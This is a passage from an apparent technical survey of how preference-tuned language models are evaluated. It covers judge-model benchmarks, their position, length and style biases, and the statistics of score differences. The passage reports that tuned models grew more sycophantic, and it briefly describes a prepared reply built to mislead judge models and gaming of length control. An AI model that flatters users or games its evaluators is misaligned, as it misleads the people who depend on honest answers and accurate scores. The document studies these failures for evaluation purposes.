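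DPO's gain on Tülu 3 is well supported by these standards. IFEval rose by 8.3 points and IFBench by 4.8, and the math and AlpacaEval 2 scores also rose. The 12 extra prompts that Qwen2.5-0.5B satisfied after DPO are much weaker evidence, because they come from a single run with no IFBench score.

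## Open-ended answers compared by a judge model

Evaluators usually give open-ended answers to a judge model, a strong language model that scores them or picks the better of two, because no program can check whether a travel blog post is engaging or an explanation is clear, and asking people is slow and expensive.

### How the three standard benchmarks work

MT-Bench is the oldest of the three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. It has 80 hand-written questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role-play and math, and every question has a follow-up. For one question, the model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge can compare two models' answers, but published results are usually a single model's average score on a scale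 from 1 to 10.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple requests, chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each request. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

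In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The team discarded the weaker prompts and drew two from each of 250 topics. The judge model first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy loss counts more than a narrow one.

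| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (2024) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 simple requests | 500 demanding requests | 80 questions with follow-ups |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | an early GPT-4 | none in the usual version |
| Judge's output | a probability | one of five verdicts | a score from 1 to 10 |
| Order of answers | random | both orders | only matters in pairwise use |
| Result | win rate | win rate | average score |

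Both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard have been checked against human votes. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Arena-Hard ranked 20 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.93. These results are good evidence that a judge can rank models that differ a lot, but weaker evidence that it can compare an SFT checkpoint with its preference-tuned successor, because those two models are much more alike.

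Using the same strong opponent makes results comparable across papers, but that opponent beats a small model on almost every prompt. Qu and colleagues report an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 3.7% for Llama3-8B after SFT and 17.7% after DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that the DPO model would beat the SFT checkpoint on about 85% of prompts, since its odds against the shared opponent are 5.6 times as high. This is only an estimate, so it's better to also have the judge compare the two checkpoints directly, with a 50% win rate meaning no change.

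### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model based on preference data alone. They start from what the data contain (prompts, two answers to each prompt, and a label for the preferred answer) and then set two requirements for any score.

The first requirement is that, for a single prompt with one answer from the model and one from the opponent, the score must rise with the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer. The second is that cases must count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model gives a good answer 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score of the good answer plus 0.3 times the score of the bad one. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of opponents' answers.

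The second requirement turns the score into an average over single cases, and the first determines what goes into the average. Only one family of formulas remains:

$$
\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Bigl[h\bigl(p(y \succ y_0\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the opponent's answer, and $p(y \succ y_0\mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. The function $h$ can be any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate.

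Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because it uses stored answers that the model might never generate. An average reward meets it only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, then under that model they must prefer A to C with probability 0.78, but people may not. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a better DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better win rate, so they recommend choosing among saved checkpoints by win rate.

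The proof is sound, but the word "only" depends on accepting that a score should be an average. Someone worried about one dangerous reply in a thousand would reject that requirement, because one such reply hardly changes the average.

The theorem also leaves open the choice of prompts, opponent and source of preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like long answers, 40 like short ones, and a tuned model differs only in writing more. Its win rate is 60%, although 40 people get a worse answer every time, and a different group of raters could reverse the result. When a benchmark replaces the raters with GPT-4 Turbo, the score depends on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences rather than those of the people who labelled the training data. The argument therefore supports measuring win rates in general, but not any particular leaderboard.

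### Order of the answers

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, so the two hardly differed in quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. An early Claude model was consistent for only 23.8%. The test is harsh because the answers are nearly identical, but two checkpoints of one model can also write very similar answers.

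Randomising the order of the two answers cancels the judge's position bias on average. Judging every pair in both orders also shows how large the bias is. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs twice, once in each order. It picks the tuned model both times in 36 pairs, picks the SFT checkpoint both times in 24, and changes its choice in the other 40. The tuned model's win rate is 56% if the evaluator counts each of those 40 pairs as half a win, and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. Papers use both rules, so a report has to state which one it uses.

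Changing the judge prompt can also make verdicts more consistent. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%. They left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because a consistent judge can still be wrong and the examples might introduce new biases.

### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

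GPT-4 Turbo was not immune to longer answers on AlpacaEval 2, though. Asking a model for "as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference for model $m$ over opponent $b$ from three terms:

$$
q = \sigma\Bigl(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Bigl(\frac{\text{len}(y)-\text{len}(y_0)}{s}\Bigr) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Bigr)
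$$

The first term is the general difference between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh flattens the effect of very large ones. The third allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each request. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions again gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long.

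Here is the adjustment for two prompts, with invented numbers and a length coefficient $\phi$ of 0.8:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Extra length, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.37 | |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.60 | |
| Predicted preference | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| Prediction without the length term | 45% | 25% | 35% |

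The model seemed almost level with its opponent, but 11 points of its win rate came from longer answers.

On the real leaderboard, a GPT-4 version from June 2023 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on preferences. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is inconclusive (p = 0.07).

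The choice of score can change which training method looks best. For Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues report that CPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, has a higher raw win rate than DPO (14.5% against 13.1%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (16.5% against 17.2%).

The length correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were clearly better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the short answers' losses to length, which produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% when the raw rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

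The length correction can also misjudge models that weren't tuned to exploit it. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which a model wrote much more than its opponent with prompts on which it wrote only a little more. If a tuned model's answers are longer by about the same amount on every prompt, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model term. Some of the advantage from length then counts as quality. If a model instead writes more on the requests where detail helps, the correction removes part of a real improvement.

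A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Users read answers at their actual length, so a report should also include the raw win rate and the average answer lengths.

### Style

Li and colleagues extended this approach to formatting. Their regression for Arena-Hard includes the differences between the two answers in length and in the density of headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The style coefficients are the same for all models, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate length coefficient for each model.

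To test the control, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B different system prompts and compared its scores:

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the model's ordinary score by 9 points but did not raise its style-controlled score. Li and colleagues conclude that changing length or markdown cannot raise the controlled score. The third row suggests that style control can also overcorrect. Extra markdown raised the model's ordinary score by only 0.4 points, but after style control the model scored 6.8 points below the uninstructed version. Because the coefficients are shared across models, style control removes the average benefit of formatting even from a model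 that didn't benefit. If a tuned model's win rate drops sharply after style control, evaluators should check whether its formatting had helped it before the correction.

The developers released a second version of Arena-Hard in 2025, with new prompts, opponents and judges, and made style control part of its official setting. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Style control only covers features that a program can count. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a collection they assembled from many existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, and found no correlation. When a judge rated separate qualities of an answer, its overall verdict depended more on style than on factual accuracy or safety. The judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may notice more errors, but the finding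 is a good reason not to treat a win rate as a summary of a model's other qualities.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes the most extreme case, a "model" that gave the same prepared text in reply to every prompt and achieved high win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and a high score on MT-Bench. The text was designed to mislead the judge, so ordinary preference optimisation is unlikely to produce anything like it. Still, length control didn't prevent it, and anyone who read two of the replies would have noticed that they were identical.

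### When the judge and the training data share a taste

All these biases matter more after preference optimisation, because the training data may share them. For example, GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2. Developers may also use a reward model trained on similar labels to select pairs or give rewards. Tuning can then raise a model's win rate by training it to produce answers that this family of judges rates highly.

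In an invented example, the model that labels the preference data chooses answers that end with a short summary 70% of the time when the content is equally good. DPO then trains the new model to add a summary to every answer. When the labelling model is also the judge, it chooses the new model's answers over the SFT checkpoint's on 70% of prompts, although the content hasn't improved. A judge unaffected by summaries would choose the new model's answers on 50%.

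Over-optimisation is also harder to detect in this setting. It was visible in the earlier experiments with DPO because the win rates judged by GPT-4 eventually fell. If the judge shares the flaws of the training labels, the win rate may keep rising while the answers get worse.

This could partly explain the DPO gain that Qu and colleagues report on AlpacaEval 2, since they trained on UltraFeedback. It can't fully explain the gain for their Llama model, whose math score also rose.

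#### A second judge

The quickest check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another developer. If the tuned model beats its SFT checkpoint 64% of the time with a GPT judge but 54% with an unrelated one, much of the gain may be specific to the first judge.

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked five models in the same order, but the scores varied much more. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 28.2% when Claude was. Part of this difference is general leniency, because Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates. The five models were far apart in quality, so judges might still disagree on two similar checkpoints.

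*Replacing Judges with Juries (2024)* proposes a panel of judges from different model families. Li and colleagues tried a simpler version that combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 Turbo alone placed OpenAI's models 0.6 ranks too high on average and Anthropic's 0.8 too low. With the pair, the shifts were −0.4 and +0.4. These averages cover only nine models, so they are weak evidence that the pair is less biased. A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share, and many models learn from similar preference data.

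#### Calibrating a judge

AlpacaEval 2 averages the judge's probabilities, which is most useful if a probability of 0.7 means that about 70% of people would prefer the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small judges to predict that percentage. When asked for its confidence without this training, Gemma-2-9B agreed with the majority label about 78% of the time, and their best method raised this to about 87%. The trained judges were also more consistent when the answers swapped places.

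However, the preferences in the training data came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a given distribution of preferences, but only tests this on another model's. The trained Gemma judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of a separate dataset. A simpler method, rescaling the untrained Gemma judge's probabilities with a single number, gave a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained version (0.083 against 0.088), though training worked better for Qwen.

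Evaluators can check their own judge on a sample of answers that people have rated, but they need comparable statistics for the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, had GPT-4.1-mini and two people rate 300 passages that models had written to fill gaps in stories. The judge's ratings had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with the two people's. The researchers describe this as only slightly below human agreement (0.65), but that figure is Cohen's kappa, not a rank correlation, so the comparison means little.

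#### Human raters

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence of what people think of preference-optimised models. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ratings from a large international group, and two years later invited 530 of the same people to compare four models without knowing which was which: the DPO-trained model, the original, a version tuned to each person, and one that received a description of the person in its prompt.

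When participants saw one answer from each model, they chose the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the DPO model in 28.5% and the original in 22.0%. Length explains much of the DPO model's lead over the original. The two tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, a difference of 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, compared with the DPO model's observed advantage of 1.31.

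The tuned models were also more sycophantic, scoring half a point higher on a ten-point scale for excessive agreement and flattery. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant and rank the same conversations. It recovered the models' overall strengths almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), although it swapped the top two. But it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% for the participants' own ratings. It also showed a much stronger position bias than people did.

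Length and sycophancy influenced people and simulated users about equally, so human raters won't expose a judge's preference for flattery if they share it. They can still expose a preference that only the judge has, such as one for a certain layout.

#### Questions with known answers

A correctness test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *JudgeBench (2024)* consists of answer pairs in which only one answer is objectively correct. With Arena-Hard's judge prompt, GPT-4o identified the correct answer in 75% of math pairs but only 51% of knowledge pairs, and 57% overall. Newer judges should do better, but a judge's verdicts on factual questions don't deserve much trust until it has passed such a test.

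Zheng and colleagues found that a judge model can accept wrong solutions even to problems it can solve. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect math answer in 14 of 20 trials with the normal judge prompt, in 6 when prompted to reason first, and in 3 when also given a reference solution. Evaluators should therefore supply reference answers wherever they exist.

The math benchmarks are also a good test for shared taste. A program has already marked both models' answers, so an evaluator can have the judge compare the texts, without the answer key, on problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If the judge often prefers the tuned model's wrong answers but rarely the SFT checkpoint's, the tuned model's style is outweighing correctness. Pairs in which both answers are right are useful too, because a strong preference between them must come from the explanation or the presentation.

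### When win rate and accuracy disagree

Qu and colleagues' results include clear cases where the win rate rises while accuracy falls. The table combines their AlpacaEval 2 results with the GSM8K scores from the math section.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SFT | 3.7 | 6.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama3-8B | DPO | 17.7 | 19.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama3-8B | R-DPO | 18.2 | 19.5 | 39.6 |
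| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 4.8 | 8.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 13.1 | 17.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 6.8 | 9.4 | 67.5 |

R-DPO has a slightly higher win rate than DPO for Llama, and ORPO has a higher win rate than SFT for Qwen, but both rankings are reversed on the math scores.

Training on checkable constraints raised Tülu 3's IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that users strongly preferred chat models to the pre-trained models behind them, although the two scored almost the same on tests such as MMLU.

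Both scores may still be correct. Most AlpacaEval requests need no calculation, so a model can get worse at arithmetic without giving worse answers to them. A judge may also miss mistakes in the answers to the few that do. A clearer explanation helps a user but doesn't raise the score when a program checks only the final number.

A report should list win rates and benchmark scores in separate columns for each checkpoint and never average them. It should give the raw and adjusted win rates, the average length of each model's answers, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Readers also need to know the exact version of the judge, the judge prompt, the opponent, the prompts and the generation settings. *RainbowPO (2024)*, for example, gives a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens for AlpacaEval 2.

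The conclusion should state both results, as in "on everyday requests, the judge preferred the R-DPO model's answers, but the model solved fewer math problems". Whether that trade is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. It might be acceptable for a writing assistant, but a math tutor that gets more answers wrong is worse, even if its explanations are more pleasant.

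## Deciding whether a score difference is real and what it shows

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, so every score depends partly on which ones they picked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. As in an opinion poll, the task is then to work out how far the result for the sample may be from the result for the whole pool.

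### The standard error of a score

The standard error measures the typical size of that gap. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
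| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 points | 77.8% to 82.2% |
| IFEval, by prompt | 541 | 75% | 1.9 points | 71.4% to 78.6% |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% |

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that each question is independent of the others. MGSM, a multilingual math test, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. For one model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points with the plain formula and 1.62 points after allowing for these groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

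Several attempts at one AIME problem, several wordings of one GSM8K question and several instructions in one IFEval prompt form groups in the same way. When the groups are the same size, the simplest remedy is to average the scores within each group and treat that average as a single observation.

### Comparing the models item by item

In a hypothetical example, an SFT checkpoint solves 1,055 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (80.0%). After preference optimisation, the model fails 60 of the problems it had solved and solves 40 it had failed. Its total falls to 1,035 (78.5%), a loss of 1.5 points.

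Someone who has only the two total scores must treat them as independent samples. The scores have standard errors of 1.10 and 1.13 points, so their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.10^2 + 1.13^2}$, about 1.6 points. A loss of 1.5 points would be smaller than that and could easily be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions and mostly found the same ones hard. The 1,219 problems on which their marks agree say nothing about which model is better, so the comparison can rest on the other 100. With $b$ answers that turned wrong and $c$ that turned right, the paired standard error is

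$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{100 - 0.3}}{1319} \approx 0.76\text{ points}
$$

The 95% interval for the change now runs from −3.0 to −0.03 points and just excludes zero, but this is still weak evidence. A fair coin tossed 100 times would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about 5.7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold, while the normal approximation used for the interval gives 4.5%. No important conclusion should depend on which side of 5% the result falls.

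The same net loss of 20 problems can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many answers changed (all three cases are invented):

| Turned wrong | Turned right | Change | Paired standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.41 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| 60 | 40 | −1.5 | 0.76 | −3.0 to −0.03 |
| 160 | 140 | −1.5 | 1.31 | −4.1 to +1.1 |

The formula gives a rough rule that the net change must be at least twice the square root of the number of changed answers. Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model satisfied 12 more IFEval prompts after DPO than before. That gain exceeds the noise only if the result changed, in either direction, on no more than 36 prompts, and we can't tell from their totals how many changed.

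Readers could check such claims if papers published the results for each question. If papers don't, Miller asks authors to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. In Miller's fictional example, one model leads on two of three benchmarks and looks like the better choice, but only the other model's lead on the third benchmark exceeds the noise.

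### Four sources of variation

The paired interval accounts for random variation from the choice of questions. When answers are sampled, it also accounts for some of the random variation in the answers, but it can omit other sources entirely.

| Source | What would differ in a repeat | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | the questions | standard error over questions or groups of questions |
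| Sampling | the tokens that the model happens to pick | several test runs of the same model |
| Training seed | the order of the training data and other random choices | several models trained in the same way |
| Hardware and software | rounding, and so which of two nearly tied tokens wins | the same test on another machine or program |

#### Sampling

Miller separates the first two sources. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single attempt at it. With $K$ attempts per question, the variance of the average score is

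$$
\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)
$$

More attempts shrink only the second term. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single attempt. Two attempts then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On 30 AIME problems of this kind, 16 attempts each would lower the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.6. This is larger than the figure of a little over 2 points given for 16 attempts in the math section because it allows for a different set of 30 problems as well as the variation between repeat runs on the same set.

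In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of math problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest in their results for AIME 2024 is 8.9. Either way, a single run on a set this small is nearly useless, and they recommend at least ten runs.

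They then retested published models under the same conditions. The starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The developers of Open-RS had trained it further with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on contest math. In the retest, one of their models, Open-RS2, averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so its lead of 2.6 points had a standard error of 2.9. Another team's model, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, and its lead of 8.3 points was more than three times its standard error.

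These calculations divide each standard deviation by the square root of ten, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues skip this step in their opening illustration, which compares the improvements with the full spread of the starting model's runs and suggests that none of the newer methods clearly beats the starting model. Their detailed results support the milder conclusion that most of the gains disappear but a few survive. The models date from early 2025 and came from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, but a DPO model tested once on AIME would have the same problem.

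Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to one across the questions in a true-or-false test. Sampled answers score 67% on average. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it gets a question right whenever its chance of being correct is above one half. This is true of three quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 75% even though the model is the same.

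Miller also suggests using token probabilities instead of written answers on tests that need no reasoning. This removes the sampling noise, but it does not detect refusals or rambling, the same flaw that makes option scoring a poor test of preference optimisation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, because temperature changed some scores by up to 15 points. This suits comparisons between finished models. When comparing a model before and after training, however, it adds temperature as a second difference between the two versions, and tuning it on the test questions inflates both scores.

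#### Hardware and software

When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points. Some of that gap is probably chance. If each cluster's score averages ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by more than 4 points. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. Each score came from three runs, which is too few to rule out chance. Any real effect of the hardware or the program is likely to be similar for two checkpoints tested on the same machine with the same program.

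#### Training seed

Repeated test runs, like the 20 runs per model above, don't measure random variation between training runs, because they all use the same weights. A developer who wants to know if one particular model got worse can ignore this variation, since that is the model people will use. But a claim about a method, such as that DPO on a certain dataset lowers math scores, needs several models trained with different seeds. The standard error of their average score is at least $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between models and $m$ is the number of models. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this part of the error.

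### Many comparisons and small samples

When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm one time in 20. Over ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Over 23, the number of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, it is 69%. Li's remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten benchmarks the threshold becomes 0.5%, so the invented GSM8K loss, with a p-value of around 5%, is far from significant. The correction is stricter than necessary when the benchmarks are correlated, and it makes real losses easier to miss. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by naming one or two main benchmarks before the run and treating surprising results on the others as reasons to test again.

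Picking the best-scoring checkpoint is an easily missed form of multiple comparison. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. With the usual aim of 80% power at a 5% threshold, the smallest difference that a comparison reliably detects is about 2.8 standard errors. This table applies that to paired comparisons with one answer per question, assuming that training changes the marks on 10% or 20% of questions:

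| Test | Questions | If 10% of marks change | If 20% of marks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| IFBench | 300 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 16 | 23 |

(The figures for AIME are only rough, because the normal approximation works poorly with 30 problems.)

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models and concludes that a benchmark should have about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The worked example assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then $\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}-2\cdot\tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. With the correct variance, the formula gives about 727 questions.

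Both numbers assume no sampling noise. If each model instead writes one sampled answer per question, with the other assumptions unchanged, the comparison requires about 3,600 questions. On a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. Two checkpoints of one model usually agree more closely than Miller assumes, so comparing them takes fewer questions.

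Comparisons between training methods often have even less power, because the sample size is the number of trained models. With five models per method, an ordinary t-test has 80% power only when the methods differ by at least about two standard deviations. In Li's comparison of 20 variants, the DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so a variant would have to beat DPO by about 4.6 points for the test to have 80% power, or by nearly 8 points after the correction for 19 comparisons. Ten models per method would reduce the 4.6 points to about 3.

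### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "preserved"

An insensitive test makes it easy to report that training did no significant harm. Suppose a score falls by 4 points with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% interval, from −8.9 to +0.9, includes zero, so the drop isn't significant, but it also includes a loss of 8 points. The result therefore doesn't establish whether training reduced the model's ability, though papers often describe such results as preserved ability.

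An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of preservation. Before seeing any results, the evaluator fixes a limit $\delta$, the smallest change that would matter, and then assumes that the true change is at least that large until the data rule it out. The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests (TOST). One test has to reject a loss of $\delta$ or more, and the other a gain of $\delta$ or more. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

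A significance test and an equivalence test can give any combination of answers. These are invented results with a limit of 5 points:

| Change | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant drop? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.8 to +0.8 | no | yes |
| −1.5 | 0.76 | −2.8 to −0.3 | yes, narrowly | yes |
| −4.0 | 2.5 | −8.1 to +0.1 | no | not shown |
| −4.0 | 1.0 | −5.6 to −2.4 | yes | not shown |

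The second row is the GSM8K case, where the loss is probably real but small by the chosen standard. The result would have failed with a limit of 2 points, so evaluators have to choose the limit before testing and justify it, for example by the number of extra errors users would tolerate. If a large improvement is acceptable, it is enough to test that any loss is within the limit.

### Yuan's study of three tasks

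In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) applied equivalence testing to a DPO-trained model. Yuan knew of no earlier DPO study that had used a pre-registered equivalence test as its main measure. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, was first fine-tuned on synthetic examples about the reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. Yuan then trained it with a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length and adds a supervised term on the chosen answers. Training changed only small sets of weights added to 8 of the 32 layers.

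The dataset had 647 synthetic preference pairs. In 447 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without the numbers and dates. In the other 200, the model had to call a software tool, and the rejected answer named the wrong tool.

The tests consisted of 160 items for each of three tasks:

- **Extraction:** copy the company's stock code, the section and the filing date from a passage into a JSON object.
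- **Tool call:** write a JSON object with the right tool and the right details.
- **Routing:** reply with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE, and nothing else.

Yuan trained eight models with different seeds and set the limit at 5 points, which is 8 of the 160 items. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% intervals over seeds and over test items both lay within the limit and at least seven of the eight models were individually within it.

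| Task | Before | After (average) | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over items | Models within 5 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | equivalent |
| Tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | not equivalent |

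The tool-call result shows why it helps to calculate both intervals. The eight models lost similar amounts, so the interval over seeds is narrow and within the limit. But the losses were concentrated on a few items, with 17 of the 160 accounting for all 45 lost answers and five of those 17 accounting for 28. A different set of items could easily have given a larger or smaller loss, so the second interval is wider and extends past −5. The task would have passed with a limit of 6 points. The loss is clearly real, since both intervals exclude zero.

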